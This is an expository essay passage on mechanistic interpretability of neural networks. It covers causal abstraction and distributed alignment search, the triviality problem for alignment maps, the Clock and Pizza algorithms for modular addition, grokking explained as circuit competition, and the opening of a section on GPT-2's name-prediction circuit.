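Calling units 1 and 2 a representation of sameness is a slightly stronger claim, for which Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria: the units must carry information about whether the pair match, the network must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the units to misrepresent the pair. The patched run meets the last criterion. Its first pair is 1, 1, but units 1 and 2 have the values for an unequal pair, which makes the output wrong.

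### Rotating the activations

In a trained network, usually no group of units corresponds neatly to B₁. Training tends to spread each variable over many units and to use each unit for several variables. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody found a direct match between the algorithm and groups of units in a network trained on this task, but that researchers found a match after rotating the activations.

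A small example shows why a rotation can help. Suppose a network computes two results, s and t, each 0 or 1, and stores them in two units as p = s − t and q = s + t, which is a rotation by 45 degrees with some stretching. On one input both results are 1, so p is 0 and q is 2. On another both are 0, so p and q are 0. Suppose we want to patch only s from the second input into the first. Patching p changes nothing, because it is 0 on both inputs, and patching q changes both results. We can instead calculate s = (p + q)/2 and t = (q − p)/2, replace s with 0, keep t at 1, and convert back to p = −1 and q = 1. This changes only s, although neither unit represents s or t by itself.

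Real layers have many more units, and nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds one by training. The method comes from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), of which Geiger is also the first author. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable, and then repeats these steps many times:

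1. Run the network on a base input and on a source input.
2. Rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
3. Replace the coordinates reserved for the variable in the base run with those from the source run.
4. Rotate back, and let the rest of the network run as usual.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching intervention, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

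The network's own weights don't change. The researcher then tests the network on pairs of inputs not used in the search. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these tests in which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. An IIA of 100% means the condition for causal abstraction held in every test. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would give about 50%.

The original paper reported perfect alignments for the equality variables. It also found that the network's representation of "these two are equal" could not be split into representations of the two objects. A second experiment, on whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "animal"), also gave a perfect alignment, but the supposed representation of entailment could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the words. The perfect alignment therefore did not establish what the network was storing.

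DAS requires the researcher to search by hand for the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed this step by setting the number through training as well, and applied the improved method to the language model Alpaca.

A rotation is a limited way to translate activations, since it keeps all the distances between them and can't compute anything complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the equality experiment with a small three-layer network. With rotations, the IIA for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, as it had in the original work. When they allowed more powerful, non-linear alignment maps, the fall vanished and the algorithm fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The fall with rotations is therefore not enough to show that the separate results for the two pairs are available early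 in the network and then disappear into the final answer.

### Does every network implement every algorithm?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) had already raised a similar problem about ordinary physical objects. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires a mapping from physical states to computational ones, then implementation is trivially easy. A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different states. If a program passes through the states P, Q and P, we can label the rock's first and third states "P" and its second state "Q", and by this standard the rock has run the program.

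David Chalmers (1996) replied that the mapping must preserve causal structure. Each component of the program's state must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. Labelling a rock's states afterwards doesn't meet these conditions. Causal abstraction develops the same idea, so we might expect it to avoid Putnam's argument.

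Sutter and colleagues proved that it isn't safe if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Their theorem says that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs.** The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. **No lost information.** At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
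4. **Enough room.** The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
5. **Success.** The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from running the network on other inputs, the kind DAS uses. Roughly, the alignment map can work like an enormous lookup table that does all of the algorithm's computation itself. Since no information is lost, the activations identify the input, and the values of any algorithm's variables can be calculated from the input. When an intervention changes one of those variables, the map has to produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist.

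The toy network for the distance between two numbers breaks the second assumption, which is why we could rule out the larger-minus-smaller recipe. Recipes are harder to rule out for a network that keeps all the information in its input. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly do this, if we ignore rounding, and cite evidence that trained networks come close.

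A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps. They used reversible neural networks, which can be much more complicated than rotations. In their main comparison on the equality task, the alignment map had ten layers and the network it was applied to had three. With the most complex maps, they reached an IIA of over 80% for the two-step algorithm on an untrained network with random weights.

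They also tested Pythia language models on a task that requires completing a sentence with a name. One text introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before the name of the person Kristi gave something to, which should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the order of the names is ABAB or ABBA. Only the larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, could do the task after training, yet the alignment was perfect for models of every size before any training.

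A random network does not implement the algorithm in any interesting sense. The alignment map had learned the task and was using the network as a kind of storage, much as Goedecke's mind-reader supplied the knowledge of German. Interventions were supposed to prevent this, and they largely do when the alignment map is weak enough, but a strong map can let the experimenter supply the causal structure as well as the labels.

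Researchers could allow only rotations. Sutter and colleagues found that for the largest model, IIA with linear maps rose along with the model's own performance during training, as a useful measure should. But they admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and even with linear maps, IIA was sometimes higher than the model's score on the task.

Restricting the maps to linear ones could also exclude real cases. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored the symbols in layers like an onion's, with the direction of the activations encoding the symbol and their size encoding its position. No rotation separates these layers. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, but perhaps partly because most studies look only for linear ones. Sutter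 and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma, since researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables the network stores, while those who use unrestricted maps will find any algorithm they look for.

### Many explanations for one tiny network

Rival explanations can also arise without unusual alignment maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took networks small enough to examine exhaustively and counted the explanations that met the field's own criteria. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

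They first looked for circuits by running every possible subset of the network on its own, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. Then they interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, by checking which gate each unit's activations could stand for. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Such large numbers are possible because a unit's activations have no fixed division into 0 and 1. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count everything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only what is above 1.5. Both descriptions fit every activation, and each choice of threshold multiplies the possibilities in the next layer.

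Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched it. They tried only two of the 56 XOR algorithms they had listed. Both fitted the network with perfect IIA, in a total of 159 different ways.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when Méloux and colleagues started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a location, and none had exactly one interpretation as a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

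Some of these counts overstate the problem. Any two different subsets count as rivals, even if the two circuits differ by a single connection that hardly matters. A subset that can do the task on its own also isn't necessarily the part that does it in the full network, as with the duplicate of unit A in the toy network. The most damaging result is that two different algorithms both passed every patching test, whereas for the distance between two numbers, interventions picked out one algorithm and ruled out the other.

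Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict and control a network can likewise use either of two equally good explanations. If uniqueness does matter, Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for having one extra unit. They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for whatever the explanation leaves out. They also mention a separate dispute about whether patching can activate pathways that are dormant when the network runs normally.

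These results are a problem for realists, who think a network implements at most one of two incompatible algorithms. The claim that a network computes XOR with an AND gate and an OR gate may pass every test in use and still be no better supported than a claim that contradicts it.

### Prediction as the test

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some alignment map can match to it, because each such map gives an experimenter control over the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that all such claims are explanatory, even when true. A good explanation has to help us predict what the network will do in cases we haven't yet examined.

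They illustrate this with a circuit that solves the equality task. One part computes the answer from all four inputs in one step. Another part records whether the first pair match, but nothing uses the record. With a suitable translation, the circuit still counts as implementing the two-step algorithm. "Setting B₁ to 0" then means rewriting the part that produces the answer so that it ignores the first pair and reports whether the second pair differ. Most people would deny that this circuit compares the pairs separately. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is really about explanation, because the two-step algorithm is a poor guide to how such a circuit would behave in new situations.

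By contrast, suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the judgements, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows, provided she can tell up from down. Only the step that judges whether a pair match has to handle the new objects, and every later step stays the same. If she fails, she never had the general algorithm, and whatever she used for faces did not represent sameness in general. A network should pass the same kind of test if the alignment map picks out something the network uses. A map that works like a lookup table can't be applied to arrows, because it has no entries for them.

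Even the hand-built network fails a test like this. It makes no errors on zeros and ones, but its last step relies on the weight of 0.99, which is slightly less than 1. If the first pair is 1000, 0 and the second is 1, 0, the numbers within each pair differ, so the output should be zero. Instead it is 999 − 0.99 × 1001, or 8.01. The network makes this error whenever the numbers within each pair differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. Patching with only zeros and ones would never reveal this. The network therefore literally implements the equality algorithm, but only on a limited range of inputs.

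Prediction also matters for deciding what counts as a mistake. Suppose a trained network matches the two-step algorithm except on one pair of objects, which it treats as equal although they aren't. Whether it misrepresents that pair depends on which algorithm we compare it with, because a slightly different algorithm, with the exception written in, fits the network perfectly. The word "mistake" is literal here only if there is some reason to prefer the simpler algorithm. Geiger and colleagues see two possible reasons. The simpler algorithm may predict more, or a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it.

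Two sets of experiments support the idea that prediction distinguishes good alignments from empty ones. In the name task, Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment map with one set of names and tested it with a completely different set, and the IIA was low. Their maps had generalised to new sentences of the familiar kind, so unseen data alone doesn't explain the low IIA. The map relied on something specific to the training names, which isn't part of the ABAB–ABBA algorithm.

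*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It tests whether knowing a language model's internal variables helps to predict when its answers will be right, on tasks that include manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checks whether the algorithm's key variables are present when the model processes an input. The other reads off the values of those variables and predicts from them. Both methods worked well on familiar inputs, and they did better on unfamiliar inputs than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

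Geiger and colleagues illustrate such a change with a model that can determine whether a price lies between two numbers. The price might be given in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. According to their summary, the model tends to be right when it has matched the new input to the algorithm it already uses, much as the child does with arrows. They also point out that Huang and colleagues used only linear maps.

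This is good evidence that some variables found by intervention affect the model's behaviour beyond the original examples, but weaker evidence that the model implements a whole algorithm. Forecasting whether an answer will be right is easier than forecasting the answer, and two rival algorithms that share a key variable would yield the same forecast. Prediction on new inputs can rule out lookup tables, but it may not distinguish between the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. A task like XOR has only four inputs, so there are no new ones to test unless one extends the task.

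### Algorithms that fit only in part

Most alignments in real language models are imperfect, which makes it harder to assess whether a network implements an algorithm. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* what an IIA of 70% would mean. The algorithm might be a mostly correct account of the network, or a completely misleading one because the network does something else.

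They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. One candidate algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. If the network works this way, and the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 5 + 1 + 7, then patching the source's intermediate sum into the base run should change the output from 9 to 10, because 6 replaces 5 before the 4 is added. Other candidates add a different pair first or keep the numbers separate. A trivial candidate, whose only intermediate variable is the final sum, scored perfectly at every layer but doesn't describe how the network adds.

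In the first four layers, the model still held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it had finished the sum. In the layers between, no informative algorithm fitted perfectly. The algorithm that added the first two numbers first fitted better than those that used other orders, probably because the model can't look ahead to later numbers in the text. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs in these layers, so no single algorithm describes it on all inputs.

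They therefore assigned different algorithms to different inputs, and the trivial one to the rest. An explanation is stronger if it leaves fewer inputs to the trivial algorithm, and more faithful if its IIA is higher. Making an explanation stronger tends to make it less faithful. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms could cover at most half with a perfect IIA, whereas one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

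This improves on a percentage alone because it identifies the inputs on which an algorithm holds. But Pîslar and colleagues assigned inputs to each algorithm based on which patches had succeeded. That is reasonable when one can list all 64 inputs, or all 1,000 sums. For an open-ended task, someone would have to state in advance which algorithm applies to which inputs, or the combination would predict nothing about a new input.

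### Recognising the same algorithm in two networks

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They make altered copies of each network, changing only components that don't matter to the behaviour, so each copy should still use the original's algorithm. They then measure how close two networks are by how well a linear function can convert one's activations into the other's. If a copy is no closer to its original than to the other network, the two networks probably share an algorithm. Their score is near 1 in that case and near 0 if the copies are always closer to their originals.

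To check the score against known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs in RASP, the programming language for transformers. Each program decides whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count to detect repeats. Sun and Toneva then used Gupta and colleagues' method to produce 100 trained networks for each program. Networks based on the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it would have been hard to tell them apart by their outputs alone.

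They then applied the score to the name task, where earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters scored as equivalent, so a researcher who had explained the smaller model could predict how the larger one does the task, then test the prediction by intervening on the larger model.

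## A network trained on modular addition, described as an algorithm and as a competition

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. With a modulus of 7, 5 + 4 gives 2, the remainder after dividing 9 by 7. Small networks learn this task easily. Researchers have given a program-like description of the finished network, in which it carries out a trigonometric algorithm, and an agent-like description of its training, in which circuits compete and the fittest survive. Because the mathematics of the task is fully known, we can check both descriptions numerically.

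### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that a small transformer had learned to add by rotating. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in its input indicates that 5 comes after 4. According to their account, training arranges the numbers around a circle, and the network then does the following:

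1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Here w is 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number, the frequency, which sets how far around the circle each step goes.
2. It combines the two angles into one, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
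4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies. The answer with the highest total is the output.

The wrapping around needs no separate step, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point.

With modulus 7, frequency 1 and the inputs 5 and 4, the number 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 at (−0.90, −0.43). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or about −0.22, and a sine of about 0.97. That is exactly where 2 sits on the circle. The score for c = 2 is therefore 1, while the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, get about 0.62. Adding more frequencies widens the gap:

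| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

A single frequency is enough in principle, but when the modulus is large, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the best wrong one. With the modulus of 113 that Nanda and colleagues used, the best wrong answer under any single frequency scores above 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer.

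### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 units on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. They looked for the algorithm in the weights, the activations and the effects of ablations.

The evidence from the weights comes from the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. This modulus allows 56 frequencies. The weights that turn each number into activations contained a significant amount of only six, and the rest of the network used only five of those (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights leading from the 512 units to the answers could have taken almost any values, but they were closely approximated by ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. The error was less than 0.55% of the size of the weights.

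If the account is right, the activations along each of these ten directions should follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)). Those functions explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. For 433 of the 512 individual units, products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained over 85% of the variation.

The ablations show that the network depends on these quantities. Removing any one key frequency from the outputs greatly increased the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 units with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%, and it fell by 77% when they kept only the parts of those formulas that depend on a + b. The rest of what the units compute seems to be noise that slightly harms the answers.

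This is unusually strong evidence for a program-like description of a trained network. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents the result simply as a "clever algorithm" that the network learned. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures.

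The evidence establishes that the network computes cosines and sines of the sum and uses them to score the answers, but it is weaker on how the network gets them. Step 2 needs multiplication, which a single unit can't do. Nanda and colleagues assigned the step to the attention heads and the units together. Later researchers revised this part of the account.

### A second way to get the same answers

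In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had its attention fixed so that every position always got the same weight, which prevents the heads from multiplying anything. Both reached perfect accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm from the earlier study the Clock. They argue that the network with fixed attention uses a different one, the Pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints for all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

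This procedure needs absolute values where the Clock needs multiplication, and absolute values are easy for units. The toy network for the distance between two numbers computes one with just two units. An approximate identity, |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, then does the rest: the midpoint lies at half the angle of the sum, and the identity doubles it. The resulting score for each answer is

```
Pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))
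```

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and it gets close to zero when they are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint is then near the centre. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the pairs 5, 4 and 6, 3 both add up to 2, but the Pizza separates the answers much less clearly for the second pair:

| Inputs | Clock: score for 2 | Clock: score for 1 and 3 | Pizza: score for 2 | Pizza: score for 1 and 3 |
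|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 6 and 3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They restricted the network with fixed attention to one circle at a time and compared its scores with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, 75% would have seemed a reasonable fit, so a reasonable fit alone doesn't show that a formula is right.

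With only one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference. Another reason the Pizza network needs several circles is that two inputs on opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another.

A second test measured how sensitive the scores are to small changes in each input. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two inputs, so a small change to either one should have the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the other network.

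Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Most networks with circles clearly matched either the Clock or the Pizza, with a fairly sharp transition between them, though some may combine the two algorithms. Many accurate networks had no circles. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had them, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the others largely unexplained, so neither the Clock nor the Pizza describes how networks in general do modular addition.

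### Rival algorithms or levels of description?

The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms if matching parts must respond in the same way to interventions. An experimenter can run each on 5 and 4, then patch in the intermediate result from 6 and 3. Nothing changes in the Clock, because its intermediate result is the angle of the sum, and both sums are 9. In the Pizza, the score of the right answer drops from 0.90 to 0.22.

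In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues accept that the circuits can differ but argue that a single, more abstract algorithm describes them all. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both groups.

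In a network with modulus 66, the activation of a unit with frequency 11 depends only on a number's remainder after division by 6. A prime modulus such as 67 doesn't allow exact groups like these, but a unit with frequency 11 is still active only for numbers near one another on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. Several frequencies together narrow the answer down to a single number, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

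The theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention, over a wide range of moduli. Neither the Clock formula nor the Pizza formula yields this prediction by itself, so the theory does more than describe both algorithms in terms vague enough to fit any two.

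They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points, which has the same name whichever data structures programmers use to write it. They also place their description at Marr's computational level. That seems wrong, because what these networks compute is modular addition, and a description in terms of frequencies and groups is about how they compute it. It is better understood as a coarse account of the algorithm. The Clock and the Pizza are finer accounts, and predict things that the coarse one doesn't, such as which pairs a network with only one circle will get wrong.

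The descriptions so far are compatible, so a researcher could use whichever suits the purpose, but a later paper from the same group conflicts with the original account. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the weighted sums going into the units, before the units replace negative values with zero. In a Clock network, attention should already have multiplied the sines and cosines, so these sums should trace a circle. In the supposed Clock networks, they instead filled a disc, as the midpoints in a Pizza do, and the supposed Clock and Pizza networks looked nearly identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

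This is a factual disagreement about whether the attention heads multiply. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the evidence that the network computes the cosine of the sum still stands, but the units must produce that cosine from simple sums by cutting off negative values. The match in the first layer doesn't by itself show that the two networks are alike throughout. Zhong and colleagues found large differences in their outputs, which a finer description would still need to explain.

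Attempts to generalise the algorithm have also needed correction. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks perform a family of mathematical operations by extending rotation. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues (2024) reverse engineered networks trained under the same conditions to combine rearrangements of a list, and found circuits based on groups of equivalent elements instead.

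With multiplication, researchers seem to have made the opposite mistake and missed a simple algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply with a prime modulus looked as if they used every frequency, which suggested a messier method than for addition. The pattern became simple when the numbers were reordered. With modulus 7, for example, the new order is 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, which are the successive powers of 3. In this order, multiplying two numbers means adding their positions, which a network can do on a circle. The number 5 is in the fifth position and 4 is in the fourth, so their product is in the ninth, which is the same as the third because the powers repeat every six steps. The third number is 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7.

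Reordering the numbers is a kind of alignment map, and a powerful enough map can make any algorithm fit any network. This one is harmless because it only relabels single numbers, and the network still has to combine two of them.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and there is less agreement about how they do it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that a small share of the units accounted for most of the arithmetic in several models. Each of these units followed a rough rule. For example, it might be active when one of the numbers, or the result, fell within a certain range, and then raise the scores of the answers that fit. Many of these rules together usually give the answer, though no single rule does. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and argue that the models use neither a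 general algorithm nor memorised answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a different view of similar models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines linear growth with circles of several periods, such as 10 and 100. They argue that a model adds by rotating along the helix, much as the Clock rotates around a circle.

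These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A unit that is active when the sum ends in 3 looks like a rule of thumb when examined alone, but it could also be one of many units that read the same circle of period 10. The modular networks show the same difference in scale between a single unit and a whole frequency. The accounts differ in the errors they imply. A model that uses separate rules should fail on groups of inputs where too few rules apply, while a model that rotates imprecisely should mostly give answers that are close to correct on one of the circles. Real models are less tidy than networks trained on one task, so both kinds of error may occur.

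### Circuits that compete

The agent-like description comes from a puzzle about training. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied soon got every training pair right but failed on new pairs. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used their account of the algorithm to track how the network changed during training. They measured how well it would do with only the key frequencies, and how well it would do on the training pairs without them. Up to pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs. The trigonometric circuit then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, with no visible effect on performance on new pairs. That performance improved suddenly in a third phase, as the memorised solution disappeared. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda describe this as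 the point where the general algorithm becomes "competitive with" the memorised one.

Varma, Shah and colleagues gave this competition a precise meaning in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). Training often includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. They call a circuit efficient if it gives the right answers high scores with small weights. If two circuits produce equal scores, but the squared weights add up to 9 in the first and 25 in the second, the first is more efficient because its penalty is about a third as large.

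The circuits affect each other because their scores are added together. Once one circuit gives the right answers with high confidence, little error is left for the other to reduce, and weight decay shrinks weights that reduce the error too little to offset the decay. The memorising circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn. When the general circuit forms, training strengthens it and weakens the memorising one. Varma and colleagues describe this as weight being "reallocated", with the word in quotation marks in their paper. In a simulation with two fixed lookup tables of adjustable strength, delayed success appeared only when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn.

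The account also led to the prediction that memorising is more efficient below a critical amount of training data. This is because a memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, while a general circuit does not. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to add correctly and continued training them on a small part of the same data. As predicted, accuracy on new pairs collapsed below a certain amount of data, and the strength of the weight decay did not affect where this happened. Near the critical amount, at least 6 of 200 networks had partial success on new pairs, which the theory allowed for but did not strictly require.

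The theory successfully predicted behaviour that nobody had reported before, which is good evidence for it. But Varma and colleagues measured the efficiency of each circuit in separate networks, for example by training on random answers so that only memorising could work, rather than separating two circuits within one network. They also acknowledge that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, so their explanation is incomplete.

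### Frequencies as species

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, took the comparison with living things further by treating frequencies as species, the strength of each frequency (its signal) as a population, and the size of the network's representation of each number as the available resources. They trained networks without attention on addition modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. All 29 are present to some degree in the random starting weights, but usually only three to five remain after training.

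"Fittest" has a measurable meaning here. Frequencies with a stronger signal at the start were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85. A frequency survived almost every time when Ding and colleagues raised its initial signal well above the others, and rarely when they lowered that signal far enough. Frequencies whose signal shrank more slowly in the first few steps also did better. More frequencies survived when the network had more resources.

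Ecologists describe competition with the Lotka–Volterra equations. For two species, as *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations* gives them, the first equation is

```
dN₁/dt = N₁(r₁ − α₁₂N₂) − α₁₁N₁²
```

and the second is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The left side is the rate at which population N₁ changes. It grows at the rate r₁ when small, α₁₁ measures how much the species limits itself, and α₁₂ how much the other species limits it. Both can survive if α₁₁α₂₂ is greater than α₁₂α₂₁, which means that each species limits itself more than it limits the other. Suppose r₁, r₂, α₁₁ and α₂₂ are all 1. If α₁₂ and α₂₁ are 0.5, both populations settle at 2/3. If they are 2, whichever species starts with the larger population drives the other to zero.

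Ding and colleagues first fitted a general version of these equations, in which the growth of each frequency depends on all the signals and on the products of every two signals. The fitted equations explained nearly all the variation (R² was close to 1). But 29 frequencies give 435 products, and with so many adjustable numbers the equations overfitted. When Ding and colleagues used them to calculate a whole course of training, the errors accumulated and the calculation became unstable.

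They therefore dropped the products and used a simpler equation:

```
dxᵢ/dt = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢₙxₙ + bᵢ
```

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i. These equations matched the first 1,000 steps of training well, even with most of the coefficients forced to be zero. They are inspired by the Lotka–Volterra equations but are not the same.

In the simpler equation, two frequencies compete if the coefficients linking them are negative, so that a stronger signal in one goes with slower growth in the other. Some coefficients were positive, and Ding and colleagues describe those frequencies as collaborating. The frequencies also depend on one another in the finished network, which could not do the task with only one left but made almost no errors with three. "Competition" is therefore a technical term here, used much as ecologists use it when they say that plants compete for light, without supposing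 that plants want anything.

The fitted coefficients are weaker evidence of competition than the survival experiments are of fitness. The coefficients summarise how signals changed together, and two signals can move in opposite directions without either affecting the other. In the survival experiments, Ding and colleagues changed the signal of one frequency and recorded whether it survived. To confirm that two frequencies compete, they would need to strengthen one and check whether the other then survives less often.

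The comparison with species also fails for extinction. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a population of zero stays at zero because its rate of change is multiplied by its size. But when Ding and colleagues set every frequency except the strongest to zero before training, the network still ended up with four. The training procedure brought frequencies back by adjusting all the weights to reduce the loss, which was still high with only one. The recovery is not a sign of purpose, because no frequency did anything to bring the others back.

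## The GPT-2 circuit that predicts a name: attention heads named after tasks

Researchers could check a network trained on modular addition against exact formulas, but ordinary language has no such formulas, and a language model learns from many kinds of text at once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They named the attention heads after what the heads seemed to do in the task, and other researchers have used the names since.

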